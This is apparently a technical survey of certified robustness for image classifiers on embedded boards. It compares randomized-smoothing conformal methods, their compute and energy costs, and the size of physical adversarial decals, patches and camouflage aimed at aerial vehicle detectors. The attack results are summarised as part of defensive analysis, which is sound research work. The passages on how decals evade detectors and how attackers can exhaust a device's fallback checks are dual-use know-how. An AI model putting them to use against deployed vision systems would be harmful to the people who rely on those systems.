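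Running ProxC first saves fewer passes as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, ProxC alone approves 29% of images, compared with 55% for the full check, and ProxC with fallback takes 1,512 passes on average. An attacker who wants to drain a device's battery could raise that average by submitting images that ProxC rejects, because each one requires the full 2,000 passes.

ProxC-A, one of two variants that change where the computation happens, uses one noisy copy for both the label and the check, so it does need only one pass. Its calibration doesn't involve the full check. Its proof also avoids the gap, because the label and the test come from the same noisy image. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25, it approved 28.8% of images, while ProxC approved 27.8%. However, its prediction is no longer fixed, because the label now depends on the noise.

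ProxC-H instead runs up to 20,000 passes on each calibration image to estimate the risk more tightly. With the large denoiser and transformer, this raised approvals at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%. It also approved 38.9% at r = 0.75, where ProxC approved nothing. For 400 calibration images, this means up to eight million passes, which would take about three days at the speed logged for the same kind of pipeline in the RCP1 experiments. These passes are needed only once, and a server can run them before the device is deployed.

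### What each guarantee averages over

The methods differ in what counts as a failure, which input changes they allow, and what they average over. The table compares them with calibration on attacked images, which Qian and Xing studied, and with the noise-free guarantee of Jeary and colleagues.

| Method | Failure | Changes covered | The failure rate is an average over | Passes per new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
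| VRCP at calibration, lip-rcp | Set omits the true label | All within r | Calibration sets and test examples | 1 |
| RSCP+, BinCP | Set omits the true label | Any within r, chosen before the noise | Calibration sets and test examples, with a small allowance for unlucky noise | About 150 or more |
| RCP1 | Set omits the true label | Any within r, chosen before the noise | Calibration sets, test examples and noise | 1 |
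| aPRCP | Set omits the true label | Random, from a known distribution | Calibration sets, test examples and changes | 1 |
| Calibration on attacked images | Set omits the true label | The attack used in calibration | Calibration sets and test examples | 1 |
| Full smoothing check | Approved prediction is not stable | All within r | Only the noise, for each image separately | 2,000 |
| ProxC | Approved prediction has changed | Any within r, chosen before the noise | Calibration sets, test images and noise | 51 |
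| ProxC-A | Approved prediction has changed | Any within r, chosen before the noise | Calibration sets, test images and noise | 1 |

Calibrating on attacked images gives no proven lower bound on coverage under other attacks. Qian and Xing's theory predicts that this calibration tolerates a wider range of attack strengths when the network's output changes slowly with the input and few scores lie near the threshold. The same two properties keep prediction sets small in the smoothing methods.

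Only the full smoothing check gives a guarantee for each image separately. Every other method in the table can meet its target while failing often on one kind of image. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this for ProxC on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, counting an approval as false if the image would have failed the full check. False approvals made up 2.8% of all images, well within the 5% limit. But ProxC approved only 47% of images, so 6% of its approvals were false. That share was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships.

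The low-compute test's probability helps identify likely false approvals. Images that scored between 0.66 and 0.88 had a false-approval rate of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth of images. A user could set a separate threshold for each class, but each class would then need its own calibration set. At r = 0.5 and a 5% limit, each set would need at least 244 images, or about 244,000 in total for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

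## Which attacks fall inside the guaranteed radius

Experiments on robust prediction sets for images have used ℓ2 radii from 0.02 to 0.75. The ℓ2 norm combines the changes to all the pixel values, so an attack of size r spread evenly over d values changes each one by r/√d. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an attacker can change every value by 1.15 grey levels (steps of 1/255) within a radius of 0.25. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so an attacker can change each one by only 0.16 of a level within the same radius.

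Image files store values as whole levels, so an attacker who has to submit a file would concentrate the change in fewer values. At r = 0.25, the attacker can change 4,064 values by one level, 1,000 values by two levels or ten values by 20 levels. The table gives the ℓ2 size of some larger changes.

| Change | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by one level | 0.22 | 1.5 |
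| Every value by 8 levels, a common test attack | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| Whole image brighter by 0.05 (13 levels) | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| One pixel by 0.5 in all three channels | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Patch over 5% of the image, by 0.5 in every channel | 6.1 (7 × 7 pixels) | 43 (50 × 50 pixels) |

On the larger image, the common test attack is 49 times the size of a 0.25 radius. Just rounding the brightness values to whole levels typically changes such an image by 0.44, which also exceeds that radius.

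Some important attacks still fall inside the guaranteed radius, including those that pushed the coverage of ordinary prediction sets below its target in the first tests. But these attacks require precise control over individual pixel values, so the attacker usually has to alter the image after the camera has taken it, for example on a data link. An attacker who can only change the physical scene has to make much larger changes.

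### Patches, decals and camouflage

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) presents a two-metre decal for the roofs of vehicles seen from above. At the paper's reference resolution of 5.6 cm per pixel, the decal is about 36 pixels wide. If it changes every value it covers by 0.5, its ℓ2 size is 31. To stay within a radius of 0.25, it could differ from the paint beneath it by only about one grey level. The coverage theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a decal, even if a smoothed classifier handles it well in practice.

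Physical attacks on aerial images work, but how well is uncertain. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) printed patches on coated paper and filmed three cars with and without them. They measured the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that it has found an object. In a side street, patches on the roof cut the mean score by 66% to 80%, and patches around the car cut it by 25% and 57%. In a car park, roof patches cut it by 79% on a blue car, 49% on a grey one and 25% on a white one. The paper's text gives 85% as the largest reduction, but the largest in its table is 80%.

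The filmed cars had either an optimised patch or none, so the effect of the pattern cannot be separated from the effect of covering the roof. In a digital test on the car park images, patches of random colours cut the score by 51%, more than the optimised prints did on the grey and white cars.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report physical results with the same scores and frame counts, so their paper doesn't provide a second trial. Their digital tests show the value of a control, because a random patch cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from 56% to 20%, while an optimised roof patch cut it to 6%.

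Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles, using only colours they had measured on a real printer. As a control, they subtracted the failures caused by an unoptimised decal of the same size. The net success rate was 60% against the weakest of six segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and 2% against the strongest. Against four object detectors, it was at most 2.6%.

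Seen from almost directly above, the decal fooled one segmentation network in 69% of views from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. The decal also has to work on every vehicle and from every position. In 24 test frames, printable decals optimised separately for each frame succeeded every time, while the single decal meant for all vehicles succeeded in 42%. An attacker who alters the digital image can tailor the change to that image, which helps to explain why tiny digital changes can be so effective.

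Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. No attack succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range. They calculate that the true success rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence, which doesn't rule out the 12.1% they found in simulation. This limit is too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%.

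Camouflage over a whole vehicle changes even more of the image. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimise a vehicle's entire surface texture against several detectors and report that it also fools detectors not used in the design. If a vehicle fills a tenth of a 224 × 224 image and its texture changes each value by 0.2, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 25. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) develops patterns closer to real camouflage, but its tests are digital and it doesn't claim physical stealth.

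Most of these attacks try to hide the vehicle from a detector. If the detector misses the vehicle, a classifier that works on the detector's crops never receives an image of it, so it produces no prediction set. Robust coverage for the classifier doesn't prevent this failure, even if the radius is large enough to cover the attack.

### Why stronger noise does not reach that far

Adding more noise, by raising σ, increases the certified radius. But with 2,000 noisy copies, BinCP still returns every label once r exceeds about 2.7σ. Covering the two-metre decal would therefore take a σ of at least 11.5, when pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

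A network can recover coarse shapes from a noisy image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging over a block of k × k pixels divides the noise by k. At σ = 0.5, blocks of 5 × 5 pixels reduce the noise to 0.1 and leave a 224 × 224 image with about 45 × 45 blocks, enough to recognise many objects. At σ = 1, reaching the same noise level requires blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, which leaves about 22 × 22 blocks. At σ = 11.5, only about four blocks remain in the whole image, too few to tell a truck from a car.

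Published accuracy falls long before that point. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best of their noise levels for each radius and measured how often the smoothed classifier gave a correct label that was provably stable:

| Radius r | Correct and provably stable | Best σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 3.0 covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels changed by 0.5, but at that radius only one predicted label in eight is both correct and certified. Newer networks do better, but the radii used in evaluations have not grown. Zargarbashi and colleagues' main ImageNet comparison, published in November 2026, uses a radius of 0.14. Prediction sets also deteriorate as the radius grows. With RCP1 on ImageNet, they already averaged 98 labels at r = 0.5.

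Raising the image resolution does not bring a decal inside the guaranteed radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, since there are more pixels to average. Doubling an image's width and height lets the designer double σ and the radius. But the decal then covers twice as many pixels in each direction, so its ℓ2 size also doubles and still exceeds the radius by the same factor.

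The Gaussian bound is already the best possible for given vote shares, so a better proof can't extend the guarantee. Protection against patches therefore requires either more information about the network or a different kind of randomness.

The underlying problem is the shape of the ℓ2 ball. A radius of 43 would cover a 50 × 50 patch, but it would also cover a change of 28 levels to every value in the image. A designer who wants protection only from patches would have to protect against these image-wide changes too.

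### Guarantees for other kinds of change

Other norms have the same difficulty. VRCP, by Jeary and colleagues, supports ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bounds, and BinCP has an exact ℓ1 version. The 50 × 50 patch has an ℓ1 size of 3,750, far beyond any useful radius. Its ℓ∞ size is only 0.5, but an attacker with that budget could turn every image into the same uniform grey. The prediction set for the grey image would have to contain the true label of at least 90% of all images. With ten equally common classes, it would have to include at least nine.

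A better approach is to randomise the quantity the attacker can change. For brightness, the defender adds one random offset to the whole image, drawn from a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. An attacker who brightens the image by 0.05 moves the centre of this Gaussian by half a standard deviation. The usual bound applies, so a label that passes on 60% of the copies still passes on at least 40%. On a 224 × 224 image, this change has an ℓ2 size of 19. The guarantee can cover such a large change because the attacker chooses one number instead of 150,528.

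The proof holds only if two brightness changes add up exactly, and they don't when pixel values reach black or white. Rotations don't add up exactly either, because each one interpolates between pixels and loses the corners, so the proof must account for the resulting error. Researchers have certified single labels against both kinds of change, but such a guarantee covers only the chosen transformation. It doesn't cover an attacker who brightens the image and also alters a few pixels.

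Certified defences against patches rely on a patch covering only part of the image. *CrossCert* (2024) and *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) belong to a line of work that includes PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and derandomized smoothing. In derandomized smoothing, the network classifies the image many times, using only a small part of it each time, and the most common result is the final prediction. A patch can change only the classifications of the parts it touches, whatever its colours.

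None of these patch defences appears to have a conformal version as of November 2026.

| Change to the input | Methods with guaranteed robust coverage |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 | RSCP+, CAS, BinCP, RCP1, VRCP, lip-rcp |
| ℓ1 | BinCP, VRCP |
| ℓ∞ | VRCP |
| Flipped bits in graph data | CAS, BinCP |
| Brightness or rotation | None apparent |
| Patches | None apparent |

The gap looks easy to close in theory. The CAS paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues defines robust coverage for any set of allowed changes, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski designed BinCP so that other certificates can replace the Gaussian one. Suppose a network classifies a 224 × 224 image from one 25-pixel-wide vertical band at a time, using all 224 positions and wrapping around at the edges. A decal 36 pixels wide touches at most 36 + 25 − 1 = 60 bands, or 27% of them. If calibration requires a label to pass on 60% of the bands, the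 robust set would include every label that passes on at least 33%. The usual coverage argument applies, with no sampling error because the network evaluates every band.

The sets may be too large to use, because a network that sees one ninth of the image at a time will often be unsure. The decal also takes up more of a close crop. In a crop five metres wide, a two-metre decal spans 90 pixels and touches 114 bands, so the required share drops to 9% and most labels would probably enter the set. The method also uses 224 forward passes per image, more than the 150 that BinCP needs on CIFAR-10.

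### Behaviour beyond the radius

Even when the certified radius is small, smoothing might help against larger attacks, because real networks can do better than the worst case in the bound. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attacked CIFAR-10 images and compared ordinary sets with smoothed ones, without loosening the threshold for either. Coverage of the ordinary sets fell to nearly zero at very small radii, while the smoothed sets lost coverage much more slowly. In the RCP1 experiments, Zargarbashi and colleagues found the same resilience with a single noisy copy, even under a stronger attack designed for smoothed classifiers. So smoothing gives more protection than its theorem guarantees, at least against ℓ2 attacks on small images.

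This may not carry over to decals. Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random noise drowns out small adversarial changes, but a decal covers enough pixels for the noise to average out. Over an area of 36 × 36 pixels, the average of noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of only 0.014, so a decal that differs from the roof by 0.5 stays clearly visible. When Shrestha and colleagues design their decals, they also remove texture too fine for the camera to resolve, which leaves the coarse structure that noise hides least.

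The evidence on weather is no better, because Woo and Lee did not test a smoothed detector. When they applied simulated snow, rain, fog and changes in light and colour to their aerial images, the detector's precision fell from 56% to 34% even without a patch. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list the link between their guarantee and shifts in the data as an open problem.

A more direct remedy for weather is to calibrate on images taken in the same conditions, which restores the ordinary guarantee without any noise. Ghosh and colleagues' weaker guarantee for random changes could also suit weather. Neither remedy covers a decal designed by an attacker. A useful experiment would be to photograph vehicles with optimised decals, unoptimised decals and no decals, and compare the coverage of smoothed and ordinary sets on the same images. No such comparison appears to exist yet.

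## Compute, energy and set size on embedded hardware in 2026

A designer can check whether a method fits a device with one multiplication:

forward passes per second = objects per frame × frames per second × passes per object.

Suppose a drone's detector finds 10 objects in each frame and the camera delivers 10 frames per second, so the classifier must handle 100 objects per second. A processor that runs 1,000 classifier passes per second can give each object 10 passes. BinCP counts the noisy copies of an image on which each label's score meets a threshold. It needs about 150 passes per object, 15 times the number available. RCP1 uses one noisy copy, so it needs only one pass per object.

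### How many passes a board can run

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with fixed networks, measures speed on real boards. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* lists its ResNet-50 results for two embedded modules, AGX Orin and the smaller Orin NX. The newest of these results date from 2023, but researchers were still testing on Orin boards in autumn 2026. For the even smaller Orin Nano, *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026) reports 2.2 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50 that recognises places, or about 455 images per second processed one at a time.

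| Board and setting | Passes per second | Passes per object at 100 objects per second | Objects per second at 150 passes each | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin, full speed | 6,424 | 64 | 42 | – |
| AGX Orin, power-saving | 3,526 | 35 | 23 | 6.7 mJ |
| Orin NX, full speed | 2,641 | 26 | 17 | – |
| Orin NX, power-saving | 1,682 | 16 | 11 | 8.9 mJ |
| Orin Nano, one image at a time | 455 | 4 | 3 | – |

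No board in the table can process 100 objects per second at 150 passes each. AGX Orin at full speed is 2.3 times too slow, and Orin Nano is 33 times too slow. With 2,000 passes per object, the number used for BinCP's best published set sizes, AGX Orin would be 31 times too slow.

Smaller images need less computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues ran 100,000 passes on CIFAR-10 images in 91.8 seconds on an Orin Nano. That is about 1,090 passes per second, enough for 10 on each of 100 objects. On a Raspberry Pi 4, they ran a more compact network at about 145 passes per second, enough for one per object.

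The classifier usually shares the processor with other work. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a fruit detector on an Orin Nano Super took 6.2 milliseconds per image, or about 160 images per second. The whole program processed only 67 to 75 images per second because it also spent time on work outside the network.

The simplest way to make 150 passes per classification practical is to classify each object less often. A truck that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, and a tracker can carry its prediction set from one frame to the next. Classifying 10 objects once per second takes 1,500 passes per second, which AGX Orin and Orin NX can both manage even in power-saving mode. All 150 copies should come from the same frame, because BinCP's proof applies to noisy copies of a single image. The calibration images should come from frames chosen in the same way.

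### Energy

The energy per object is the number of passes times the energy per pass. Dividing NVIDIA's power figures by the throughput gives the 6.7 and 8.9 millijoules per pass in the table. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, states in *Benchmark Suite Results* that the benchmark measures power at the wall for the entire system, so these figures include the power supply and everything else on the board.

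At 6.7 millijoules per pass, processing one object uses about 1 joule with 150 passes and 13 joules with 2,000. Running 150 passes on each of 100 objects every second would take about 100 watts, if the AGX Orin were fast enough.

Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, obtained similar figures on an Orin Nano. The board drew 4.75 watts while running an 8-bit ResNet-50 on one image at a time. Each image took 1 to 2 milliseconds, so a pass used roughly 5 to 10 millijoules.

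A board uses power even while it waits, so reducing the number of passes reduces total energy by a smaller proportion. *Pagoda* (2025) fits an energy model to AGX Orin at full speed. Each arithmetic operation uses 3.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), moving each byte to or from memory uses 141 picojoules, and the board draws another 17.9 watts whether or not it is working. Classifying 100 objects per second with one pass each adds at most 0.7 watts. A 50 watt-hour battery would run the board for 2.8 hours with the classifier off and 2.7 hours with it on.

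A single-pass method therefore saves the most energy when it lets the designer choose a smaller board. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the Orin Nano never drew more than 7 watts. NVIDIA's newer AGX Thor draws 40 to 130 watts, according to *VLA-HWBench* (2026). NVIDIA's benchmark page has no ResNet-50 result for the Thor.

### Noisy copies as a batch

Noisy copies of one image are well suited to batching because they are all available at once and go through the same network. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. By *Pagoda*'s figures, reading the weights from memory takes about 14 millijoules, and the arithmetic for one image takes about 32 millijoules. A batch of 64 copies requires reading the weights only once.

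AGX Orin processes about 1,560 images per second when given one at a time (0.64 milliseconds each) and 6,424 per second when given many at once. Part of this fourfold gain may come from accelerators that work alongside the graphics processor.

Batching helps less with large images, because even one of them keeps the processor busy. Chakraborty and colleagues raised a detector's throughput on an Orin Nano from 210 to 320 images per second with batches of 16 and 640 × 640 inputs. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a gain of 13% from batches of three 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images on AGX Orin, and no further gain from larger batches. Batching should therefore help most when classifying small crops.

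A single program should process all the noisy copies of an input. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran four instances of the same program at once, each batch took about 30 times as long, and with eight it took 70 times as long, because the programs kept interrupting one another.

Memory is seldom the limit at this scale. A 16-bit ResNet-50 used less than 3% of the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes. At 224 × 224 pixels, 150 noisy copies take up 90 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The device can also process the copies in smaller groups, because BinCP needs only a running count for each label.

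The software can matter more than the choice of method. In the *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* tests, a common way of loading the network onto an Orin Nano had not finished after hours. With its optimisation step turned off, the network ran on the main processor and took 396 milliseconds per image. A network compiled directly for the board took 2.2 milliseconds. This 180-fold difference is larger than the increase in time from running one pass to running 150.

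### Fresh random numbers

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so 150 noisy copies need 22.6 million random numbers per object, or 2.3 billion per second at 100 objects per second. Generating them on the graphics processor adds little work by comparison with ResNet-50, which does about 54,000 arithmetic operations for each input value. Generating them on the main processor and copying them to the graphics processor could easily become the bottleneck.

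Reusing stored noise is unsafe if it leaks, but the device can draw fresh noise for every frame and share it among the 10 objects in that frame. This cuts the random numbers needed to 230 million per second. Each object keeps its coverage guarantee because its noise is independent of its image. However, one unlucky draw can affect several objects at once.

### 8-bit arithmetic

Many embedded networks use 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit numbers, a change called quantization. It shrinks the network and often speeds it up, but the gain depends on the board and the software:

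- On an Orin Nano, Chakraborty and colleagues found 8-bit networks the fastest. On the older Jetson Nano, which supports 8-bit arithmetic only in part, 16-bit networks were faster.
- On an Orin Nano Super, the fruit detector took about 6.2 milliseconds with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, compared with 12.1 for 32-bit numbers on the same optimised software.
- On AGX Orin, *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports that 8-bit arithmetic sped up detectors in only one of the two ways that NVIDIA's software offers. One detector took 2.7 milliseconds that way and 3.9 the other way.
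- On AGX Thor, *LoopQ* (2026) reports that quantizing robot-control models never lowered the energy of a complete run. Those runs also included a simulator and a server, so the model accounted for only part of the energy.

The smoothing proof assumes nothing about the network, so it still holds after quantization to 8 bits. The owner has to calibrate with the 8-bit network, however, because its scores differ from those of the original.

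Adding the noise needs more care, because the Gaussian bound assumes exact real numbers and rounding can make it false. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding leaves traces of that value in the last digits of the sum. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a one-line classifier that tests whether subtracting 210/255 from the noisy value and adding it back returns exactly the same number. Noisy copies of 210/255 always pass. With 100,000 copies, the standard calculation certifies that the answer stays the same for any change up to 1.26. But at 0, which is 0.82 away, 46% of the noisy copies pass, so the answer flips.

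Voráček and Hein also built an image classifier with a certified radius of 3.8 whose result changed when they raised 512 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one brightness level, a change of size 0.09. They found no sign of the problem in ordinary networks, where corrected certificates were almost the same as the usual ones, but they worry that a dishonest supplier could build such a network to pass a safety test. Their corrected procedure takes hardly any extra time on images. RSCP+, CAS, BinCP and RCP1 rely on the same Gaussian bound, so their users need the correction too.

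*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) runs smoothing entirely in integer arithmetic, adding noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only whole-number steps. On ordinary processors and mobile devices, this was four to five times as fast as smoothing with 32-bit floating-point numbers, at similar accuracy. Voráček and Hein point out that the method does not cover some newer designs, such as transformers, and that its certificates are only approximate because it computes its radius from the continuous Gaussian.

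The error from rounding ordinary Gaussian noise is easy to account for when images are stored as whole brightness levels, though Lin, Lou and colleagues consider it hard and reject this simpler option for that reason. Adding rounded noise to a whole-number pixel gives exactly the same result as adding the unrounded noise and then rounding the sum, so the rounding can count as the network's first step and the usual bound covers it. This works only if the attacked image also consists of whole levels, as a camera's output does.

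Methods that rely on the network's weights are more sensitive to quantization. For example, Lip-rcp assumes that the output cannot change by more than the input does. Voráček and Hein estimate that 32-bit rounding adds errors of only about 10⁻⁸ in such networks. With 8-bit numbers, however, a tiny change to the input can push an intermediate value over a rounding boundary and shift it by a full rounding step. The owner would have to add a margin for these jumps or keep the network at higher precision.

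### Calibration before deployment

Calibration needs many more passes than a single prediction, but the owner can run them before the device goes into service. The optimised network on a Jetson board is specific to its processor and software version, so a copy run on a server may round differently and give slightly different scores. Calibration scores computed on the server would then not be exactly exchangeable with new scores computed on the board.

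Calibrating on the board itself avoids this. For 1,000 images with 2,000 passes each, it would take about five minutes on an AGX Orin and about 75 minutes on an Orin Nano. VRCP's verification of the calibration images should run on a server, because it took up to nine hours even on a server's graphics card.

More calibration passes can also make up for a small number at test time. BinCP's worked example uses a required share of 60% and sets r to half of σ. With 64 passes for both calibration and testing, a label enters the set if it passes on at least 3 of the 64 copies. If the owner uses 10,000 passes for each calibration image and the device still uses 64, the same calculation raises the requirement to 11 of 64. This makes the sets smaller without adding computation on the device. Calibrating on 100 images then takes a million passes, or less than three minutes on an AGX Orin.

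### Stopping early

Most methods fix the number of noisy copies in advance, even when a few would be enough. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously with the chosen probability. The program can therefore check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Doing this with ordinary intervals would break the guarantee, because each check adds another chance of error.

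One version checks only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. It assigns 1/(k(k+1)) of the allowed failure probability to the k-th check, and these fractions add up to 1. Voráček proves that this version needs the optimal number of copies, up to a constant factor.

Voráček developed the method to certify single labels, but it also suits BinCP. Suppose a label needs a pass rate of at least 40% to enter the set, and the allowed failure probability is 0.001. If a label never passes, the device can exclude it after 32 copies. It can't do so after 16, because a label with a 40% pass rate would still have a 0.00028 chance of never passing, and the fourth check, made at that point, allows only 0.00005. A label with a true pass rate of 38% would take about 10,000 copies to exclude.

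The device doesn't have to wait for such close cases. It can stop whenever time runs out and return every label it has not yet excluded. Coverage still holds, because only excluding the true label can cause a coverage error. A busy scene then produces larger sets rather than delays, and an attacker who adds objects cannot make the processor exceed its time limit.

### Predicting the result of the passes

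*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict how a classifier's votes on 100,000 noisy copies of an input would divide among the labels. The device still runs 100 real passes to choose the label, then uses the predicted votes to compute the radius. The paper gives the saving as "nearly 600X" in one place and about 600% in another. The larger figure fits the pass counts better. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average certified radius by 5% to 10%, while using only 100 passes without the predicted votes reduced it by more than half. Collecting the votes for training took more than 180 hours.

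The method loses its guarantee in exchange for this saving. It applies a confidence interval to the predicted votes as if they were real, but the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the second network's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this network sometimes overestimates the radius. An attacker can also target it directly, since it is an ordinary network. Using its predictions as conformal scores would restore coverage on clean images but not on attacked ones.

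Someone who compresses a network after calibrating it can reuse some of the calibration work without losing the guarantee. If the old and new networks give the same result on whether the true label passes for each of 1,000 noisy copies, then the share of all possible noisy copies on which it passes has changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence. Estimating a share near 60% from scratch with 1,000 copies leaves an error of almost five points. Reuse reduces only the calibration work, since every new image still needs its own forward passes.

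### Full checks for doubtful objects

Running an expensive check only when a cheap one fails lowers the average cost but not the worst case. ProxC's fallback mode works this way, and each image that its one-pass test rejects costs 2,001 passes. For ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues report these averages:

| Radius r | Average passes per image | Worst case ÷ average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 677 | 3.0 |
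| 0.12 | 803 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1,042 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 1,512 | 1.3 |

At r = 0.25, an AGX Orin at full speed could handle six objects per second on average, but only three if every object needed the full check. Without the full check, ProxC takes 51 passes per object and the board can handle about 125 objects per second.

An attacker can raise the computing load without staying within the radius, using any object that makes the network's output uncertain, such as a partly covered vehicle or a decoy. The designer can protect the processor by limiting the number of full checks per second and withholding approval from objects that don't get one. This limit causes no false approvals, but an attacker who fills the scene with such objects can use up the checks that other objects need.

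The same idea needs an extra precaution with prediction sets. Suppose a device computes a one-pass RCP1 set and switches to BinCP when that set is too large. Even if each method has 90% coverage, the sets the device returns may not, because the choice between methods depends on the image and the noise. Calibrating both methods for 95% coverage guarantees 90% for the returned sets, since each method then omits the true label at most 5% of the time and the two together at most 10%.

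### When a larger set matters

The usefulness of a prediction set depends on what the user does with it. If a patrol ignores trucks, cars and buses but reports tanks, the set {truck, car, bus} is more useful than the smaller set {bus, tank}, because all its labels lead to the same decision. Likewise, a set of 34 dog breeds is a precise answer for someone who only needs to know that the animal is a dog. A designer can replace each label in a set with the action the user would take for it. The resulting set contains the right action at least as often as the original contains the right label, so 90% robust coverage of labels guarantees at least 90% robust coverage of actions.

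A person who has to choose among the labels needs more time to read a longer list, and has little time when a device classifies 100 objects per second. A short list is also risky because it may contain just one label, and the wrong one, as in Hu and Su's tests.

Average set size doesn't show how much set sizes vary between inputs. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that always returns 11 labels and one that returns a single label for 99% of images and all 1,000 for the rest both average about 11, but most users would much prefer the second. In the ImageNet tests at r = 0.25, RCP1's sets averaged 34 labels, but 29% of them had five or fewer. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of the sets is small enough to act on, what share is empty or contains every label, and how much these shares vary from one calibration set to another.

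### Refusing to answer when the set is large

A natural rule is to return the set if it has, say, one to five labels and to abstain otherwise. Large sets seldom miss the true label, so the misses tend to be concentrated in small sets. The share of returned sets that contain the true label may therefore be below 90%, even if coverage over all inputs is 90%.

RCP1's ImageNet result shows how large the effect could be. When r is half of σ, a 90% coverage target under attack requires 96.3% coverage on clean images, so the sets for at most 3.7% of clean images may omit the true label. If all of those images were among the 29% with short sets, 13% of the returned sets would omit the true label.

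The owner can measure the real rate on labelled images kept apart from calibration. Suppose that, out of 1,000 such images, the device answers 290 and the true label is missing from 8 of those answers. The error rate among answers is 2.8%. For RCP1, the smoothing bound also limits how much worse this can get under attack. Leaving aside the sampling error in the two counts, wrong answers can rise from 0.8% of all images to at most

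Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.008) + 0.5 ) = 2.8%,

and answers of any kind can fall from 29% to no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.29) − 0.5 ) = 14.6%.

In the worst case, the device answers half as often and up to 19% of its answers are wrong. These limits hold on average over images and noise, as does RCP1's guarantee, so results can be worse for a particular kind of object.

An owner who cares most about wrong answers can calibrate the device to limit their rate directly. To keep wrong answers below 1% of all images under attack at the same radius and noise level, their rate on clean images has to be below 0.24%. Calibrating to that limit takes at least 424 labelled images, and usually several times as many if the device is to answer often.

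The rule also lets an attacker make the device abstain by enlarging the sets, and someone then has to deal with the objects it refuses. If 71 of every 100 objects per second went to an operator, the operator could not keep up. Tracking also helps with this, because the device can refer each vehicle to the operator once instead of once per frame.

### Choosing a method

The radius in every guarantee is measured on the image that enters the network. If a device enlarges a 32-pixel crop to 224 pixels, the ℓ2 size of a change to the crop can grow up to sevenfold. A radius of 0.25 at the network may then cover a change of only about 0.04 in the original crop.

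The set sizes below are for a 90% coverage target. They come from different networks and calibration sets, so small differences between methods mean little. For the smoothing methods, "outputs" means the owner needs only the network's scores, but the network should have been trained on noisy images.

| Method | Passes per image | Access to the model | Main radii tested | Average set size | Guarantee under attack | Suits |
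|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with PTT | 256 or more | Outputs | 0.125–0.5 | CIFAR-10: 2.2 at r = 0.125; ImageNet: 10 at r = 0.25 with 1,024 passes | Average over images and calibration sets | Few objects and thousands of labelled images |
| CAS | 2,000 or more | Outputs | 0.06–0.75 | CIFAR-10: 2.8 at r = 0.25; ImageNet: all 1,000 | As RSCP+; a version also covers modified calibration images | Few classes, with a risk of tampering |
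| BinCP | 150 to 2,000 | Outputs | 0.06–0.75 | CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25: 2.4 with 2,000 passes, 3.5 with 200 | As RSCP+ | Tracked objects that need classifying about once per second |
| RCP1 | 1 | Outputs | 0.06–0.5 | At r = 0.25, CIFAR-10: 3.7; ImageNet: 34 | Average over images, calibration sets and noise | Many objects per second, and attackers who cannot keep retrying |
| VRCP at calibration | 1 | Weights of a small network | 0.02–0.03 | CIFAR-10: 5.0 at r = 0.03 | Average over images and calibration sets, with no noise | Small networks, and attacks measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ |
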